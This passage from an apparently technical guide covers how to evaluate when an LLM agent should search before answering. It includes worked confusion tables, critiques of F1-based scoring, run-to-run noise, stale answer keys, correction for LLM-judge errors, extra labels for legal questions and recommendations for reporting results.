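| Both right | Answer | 560 | 90 | 560 |
| Only retrieval right | Retrieve | 240 | 200 | 200 |
| Only the direct answer right | Answer | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Neither right | Ask or abstain | 160 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 350 | 790 |

Always retrieving would get 800 right (560 + 240), and never retrieving would get 600 (560 + 40). A perfect router would get 840 right by retrieving only on the 240 questions where it helps. A router that retrieved on 350 questions picked at random would get about 670. This router chooses well, since it gets 120 more right than the random one with the same number of searches.

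The router's 210 wrong answers call for different remedies. In 40 cases, it answered directly when a search would have led to the right answer, and a lower threshold for searching could correct these. In 10 cases, it searched and answered wrongly when it would have been right without searching. The other 160 answers would have been wrong with or without a search. The router answered 110 of these directly and searched on 50, and in all of them the agent should have asked the user or abstained.

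Of the 350 searches, 150 were needless: 90 where the answer was right with or without the search, 10 where the search turned a right answer wrong, and 50 where the answer was wrong either way. These are 43% of all searches but 20% of the 760 questions that retrieval couldn't improve. The 40 missed retrievals are 17% of the questions that needed retrieval and 4% of all questions. Anyone reporting these rates should state which total they used.

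Compared with always retrieving, the router saves 650 searches but makes 10 more errors, so it is better if an error is less than 65 times as bad as a search. Compared with never retrieving, it avoids 190 errors but uses 350 searches, so it is better if an error is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a search. The same test gives the rates for the threshold rule, f = 240/400 = 0.60 and b = 40/600 ≈ 0.07.

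Wu and colleagues ran this kind of test on seven models. One of their sets has 314 short factual questions, such as which country produces Da Hong Pao tea. They report accuracy with no search, with a forced search, and with the better of the two for each question. The size of each group can be calculated from those figures.

| Result of the two runs | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 35% | 46% |
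| Only retrieval right | 41% | 11% |
| Only the direct answer right | 3% | 19% |
| Neither right | 21% | 24% |

Always searching doubled GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 38% to 76% but lowered GPT-5.5's from 65% to 57%. When GPT-5.5 was free to choose, it searched on 49% of the questions and got 66% right, one point more than with no search. A perfect router, which searches only when that corrects a wrong answer, would have searched on 11% of the questions and got 76% right.

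These results may make search look worse than it is. The researchers limited each reply to 512 tokens, which they say may understate the value of tools. Some questions also have answers that change over time, such as who the richest billionaire in China is. If the answer key is out of date, a search that finds the current answer will count as an error.

### Needing help and getting it

In the invented example, the direct answer was wrong on 400 questions, but retrieval corrected only 240 of them. "The direct answer was wrong" and "retrieval would have fixed it" are therefore different labels, and a router can predict one well and the other badly. When2Tool and AdaSearch use labels of the first kind.

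Lin and colleagues, who developed AdaSearch, score the decision by treating "search not needed" as the positive class. A question belongs to that class if the model's direct answer is right. The score combines two figures:

- Precision is the share of the questions the router answered directly that the model got right.
- Recall is the share of the questions the model could answer directly on which the router didn't search.

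As with citation F1, the search-decision F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the example, the router answered 650 questions directly and got 500 of them right, so precision is 500/650 = 0.77. The model could answer 600 correctly without searching, so recall is 500/600 = 0.83, and F1 is 0.80.

| Router | Right answers | Searches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always retrieves | 800 | 1,000 | 0 |
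| Never retrieves | 600 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The router in the example | 790 | 350 | 0.80 |
| Retrieves only where it helps | 840 | 240 | 0.88 |
| Retrieves wherever the direct answer is wrong | 840 | 400 | 1.00 |

The last two routers get the same questions right, but the one with the perfect F1 score makes 160 more searches. Those searches are useful only if the agent abstains when it finds nothing. F1 is also a poor measure of accuracy here. Always retrieving gets 200 more questions right than never retrieving, yet it scores 0 and never retrieving scores 0.75.

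AdaSearch's own results show the same problem. With Qwen2.5-3B, raising the cut-off for answering alone from 50% to 90% increased accuracy from 36.0% to 36.8% but lowered F1 from 54.0 to 46.2. In a model trained with a penalty for each search, raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered accuracy from 33.2% to 32.1% but increased F1 from 47.3 to 48.7. A developer who chose the setting with the higher F1 would have picked the less accurate model both times.

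Balanced accuracy avoids part of the problem. It averages the share of correct decisions on questions the model can answer alone and the share on questions it can't, so always searching and never searching both score 50%. The router in the example scores 73%, the average of 500/600 and 250/400. Lin and colleagues report 76.3% for AdaSearch with Qwen and 76.9% with Llama, the best results among the methods they compared. But balanced accuracy uses the same labels, so it also doesn't measure whether a search would have helped.

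Some of the paper's F1 scores appear to be wrong. It gives 27.6 for a model that never searches and answers 27.6% of questions correctly. That model has a precision of 0.276 and a recall of 1, so its F1 should be about 43. Averaging across question sets doesn't explain the difference, because it also appears within single sets. On Natural Questions, the paper gives a smaller model 21.7 for both accuracy and F1, but the formula gives an F1 of 35.7. The paper seems to have printed accuracy in place of F1 for models that never search. Recalculating F1 from the accuracy on each set raises the average from 23.1 to 36.2 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 29.6 to 44.0 for Llama 3.2 3B. AdaSearch still scores higher, at 54.0 and 60.6.

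### Luck and random variation

A single run can't distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess. If a model guesses afresh on each run of a yes-or-no question, it has a 1 in 2 chance of being right on one run but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right on all of ten. A model that always answers "no" will still pass all ten when "no" is correct, so the test should include similar questions whose correct answer is "yes".

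Single runs also overstate how accurate a perfect router could be. Suppose a model gets each question right half the time, with or without retrieval. One run of each kind will spread the questions evenly across the four groups, and picking the better result for each question gives 75% accuracy, although no real router could do better than 50%. To avoid this bias, a developer can use half of the runs to decide which action is better for each question and the other half to score that choice.

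Repeated runs help only if the label doesn't depend on the number of runs. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, had four small models answer each question ten times without tools, and labelled a tool necessary if the model failed even once. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions, the average share labelled "necessary" was 22.5% with five runs, 28.2% with ten and 31.4% with fifteen. The share rose because more runs gave the same models more chances to fail. A model that is right 95% of the time will get all five runs right in 77% of cases, and all fifteen right in only 46%.

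A developer can do better by recording how often each kind of run succeeds. If a model gets a question right in two of five closed-book runs and four of five runs with retrieval, retrieving raises the estimated chance of a right answer from 0.4 to 0.8. The developer can then take the estimated chance for the action the router chose on each question and average it over all questions.

Agents that take many steps vary even more. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and scores varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. They warn that a reported gain of two or three points may be noise. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that 42% of agent configurations finished their task in some runs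 but not in others. Neither study tested the decision to retrieve, but search agents also take many steps, so the same caution applies.

### Wrong, outdated and disputed answer keys

An outdated answer key biases the test against retrieval. A model that repeats the old answer from memory is marked right, and if it searches and finds the new answer, the test records that retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used sets of factual questions and found that a considerable portion of the samples were out of date.

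Other answer keys were wrong from the start, or their questions had no single right answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cleaned up a popular set of factual questions. Reconciling conflicting sources reduced the set from 1,218 questions to 1,073, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 56.5. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes also spread, because new test sets copy questions from old ones without checking the answers.

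*KoSimpleQA* (2025), a set of questions in Korean, shows how to reduce these errors. Its annotators recorded up to four sources for each answer, and the researchers reworded questions whose answers could change so that they specified a date. A developer can recheck the sources before each test.

### Errors by model judges

The test needs a way to decide whether each answer matches the key. Requiring the exact wording takes little compute but rejects right answers phrased differently, which is why Lin and colleagues used a looser match to label AdaSearch's training questions. Many developers use another LLM as a judge, which introduces its own errors.

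*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct for them. The developer first has the judge grade a sample of answers whose correctness is known, and measures the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then

true accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted).

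Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. In the invented example, it will accept 66% of the direct answers and 78% of those with retrieval, so retrieval seems to add 12 points when it adds 20. For the direct answers, the formula gives (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.60, their true accuracy.

The correction works for totals but not for the labels on individual questions. If the judge's errors on the two answers are independent, the four groups will look like this.

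| Result of the two runs | True number | Number according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 544 |
| Only retrieval right | 240 | 236 |
| Only the direct answer right | 40 | 116 |
| Neither right | 160 | 104 |

Retrieval now seems to spoil almost three times as many answers as it really does. The "only retrieval right" group is about the right size, but only 151 of its 236 questions belong there. A router that used these labels would be trained on many mislabeled questions. The effect is likely to be smaller in practice, because a judge will usually make the same mistake about two identical answers.

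The formula also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of run, which may not be true. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers in four question sets with wrong ones and told 13 judge models to grade against them. Judges often rejected an answer that matched the new reference because it contradicted what they had learned in training. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with randomly swapped references and from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible replacements. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 2.3 and 1.3 points, respectively.

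A recent change in the law could cause the same conflict. The agent may find the new rule and match the answer key, but a judge model trained before the change could still mark the answer wrong. Retrieval would then look useless on questions that need it. A developer should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for direct and retrieved answers, and for recently changed facts.

People also need to check some of the judge's verdicts. For *LazyMem* (2026), three experts reviewed every verdict in tests of agent memory. One common mistake by the judge was accepting an answer that named the right person or thing but gave the wrong date or duration. The experts also found 19 questions with wrong reference answers.

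*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 claims that an automatic checker had rejected as contradicting a set of medical guidelines.

| What the audit found | Claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 |
| The claim was consistent with the guidelines, and the checker was wrong | 235 |
| The claim was right according to another source, and the guidelines didn't contradict it | 50 |
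| The claim followed a different version of the guidelines | 37 |

Fewer than half of the 606 rejected claims were the kind of error the checker was meant to catch. Many of the rejected claims also repeated one another. After grouping the repeats, the researchers had 160 distinct cases, which is closer to the amount of independent evidence.

### Labels expire when the system changes

The labels apply only to one model with one search tool. Cheng, Fan and colleagues labelled a tool necessary for 14.4% of 4,000 arithmetic problems with Qwen3-8B, and for 52.1% of the same problems with Llama 3.2 3B. In the test by Wu and colleagues, forcing a search corrected about two thirds of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers and less than a third of GPT-5.5's. A developer who changes the model therefore has to repeat both the closed-book runs and the runs with retrieval. If only the search tool changes, the closed-book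 results remain valid and only the runs with retrieval have to be repeated.

A small change to the prompt can alter the router's choices, so the test should use the exact prompt that the deployed system will use. When Cheng, Fan and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to say whether it needed a tool before solving each arithmetic problem, its decision whether to call one changed for 49% of the problems.

The labels' dependence on the model also limits comparisons between papers. Lin and colleagues warn that their F1 score is comparable only between methods that start from the same base model. Even then, training can change which questions the model answers correctly, and therefore the labels.

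### Extra labels for law

A legal test question needs more than a correct answer to score against, because an agent can get the answer right by applying the wrong rule. For example, a user might ask, "My job in Leeds ends on 15 February 2027, after 14 months. Have I worked there long enough to claim unfair dismissal?" An agent could answer "yes" because it found the new six-month rule, or because it mistakenly applied Northern Ireland's one-year rule. Three extra labels help distinguish these cases.

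| Label | For this question | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient provisions | Section 108 as amended, the rule on when the amendment applies, and the definition of the termination date | The agent stopped before it had all the law it needed |
| Date and jurisdiction | 15 February 2027, England | The agent used an old, future or foreign rule |
| Supporting citation | The passage in the official text that sets the six-month period | The cited source doesn't support the claim |

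A developer can use the sufficient provisions to test directly how well the router judges its context, by supplying all of them in one version of a question and leaving one out in another. The agent should answer the complete version without searching for more law, and should retrieve the missing provision for the incomplete one. As with CALRK-Bench, the two versions need separate scores.

A developer can test dates in the same way, by changing the termination date to 15 December 2026. Fourteen months is then too short unless an exception applies. An agent that gives the same answer to both versions is ignoring the date. The label should also record when someone last checked the law, so the developer knows which answers to review after an amendment.

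The citation label can change the result of the test. Suppose an answer in the invented example counts as right only if it cites a supporting source, and every right answer with retrieval does so. Direct answers then no longer count, so 800 questions need retrieval. The router retrieves on only 290 of them and misses the other 510. It could therefore be useless to a solicitor who needs citations, even if it suits a trivia service that doesn't.

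Some legal questions have no settled answer. A test of general knowledge can drop disputed questions, but a legal agent will meet them in practice, so it is better to keep them in a separate group where the agent is expected to set out the conflicting authorities.

### What to report

Every report should include the two simplest policies, always retrieving and never retrieving. It also helps to include a random router that makes the same number of searches as the router being tested, to separate the benefit of choosing well from the benefit of searching more. If the router has an adjustable threshold, the developer should plot accuracy against resource use at several settings. *Beyond the Query* compares its routers across the same cost settings, which is fairer than comparing a router that searches often with one that rarely does. The report should give accuracy and resource use separately,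 not just a combined figure such as Tokens Per Correctness.

Confidence intervals should account for the fact that every policy was tested on the same questions. In the example, the router and always retrieving give different results on only 70 questions. The router is right on 30 of these and always retrieving on 40. Always retrieving therefore scores 1 percentage point higher, with a 95% interval of −0.6 to 2.6 points. Treating the two results as coming from separate sets of questions would make the interval more than twice as wide. If several questions are variations on one case, the calculation should treat them as a group.

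*Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2026) reports paired comparisons of this kind on 770 questions. A trained router and a set of hand-written rules got the same questions right, although the router retrieved on three questions where the rules didn't. The paper also reports that the router's low-confidence fallback never activated, so the test provides no evidence about whether the fallback works. Readers couldn't have known this from the accuracy figures.

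A developer can report calibration by grouping the direct answers by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. Suppose 600 answers have an average confidence of 0.95 and 80% are right, while the other 400 have an average of 0.40 and 30% are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, and their average weighted by group size is 0.13. The gap in the high-confidence group matters more if errors are serious, because it can make the router skip useful searches.

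| What to report | In the worked example |
|---|---|
| Missed retrievals, as a share of questions that only retrieval got right | 40 of 240, or 17% (95% interval 12–22%) |
| Needless retrievals, as a share of questions that retrieval couldn't improve | 150 of 760, or 20% (17–23%) |
| Wrong answers that retrieval would not have corrected | 110 given directly and 50 after a search |
| Accuracy and searches | 79.0% with 350 searches |
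| Baselines | Never retrieving 60.0%, random choice 67.0%, always retrieving 80.0% |
| Paired difference from always retrieving | −1.0 point (−2.6 to +0.6) |
| Calibration | Average gap of 0.13, and 0.15 among confident answers |
| Repeated runs | The number of runs of each kind, and how much the scores varied |
| Quality of the labels | The date of the answer key, the judge's error rates, and how many verdicts people checked |
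| Set-up | Model version, prompt, search tool, search limit and dates of the searches |
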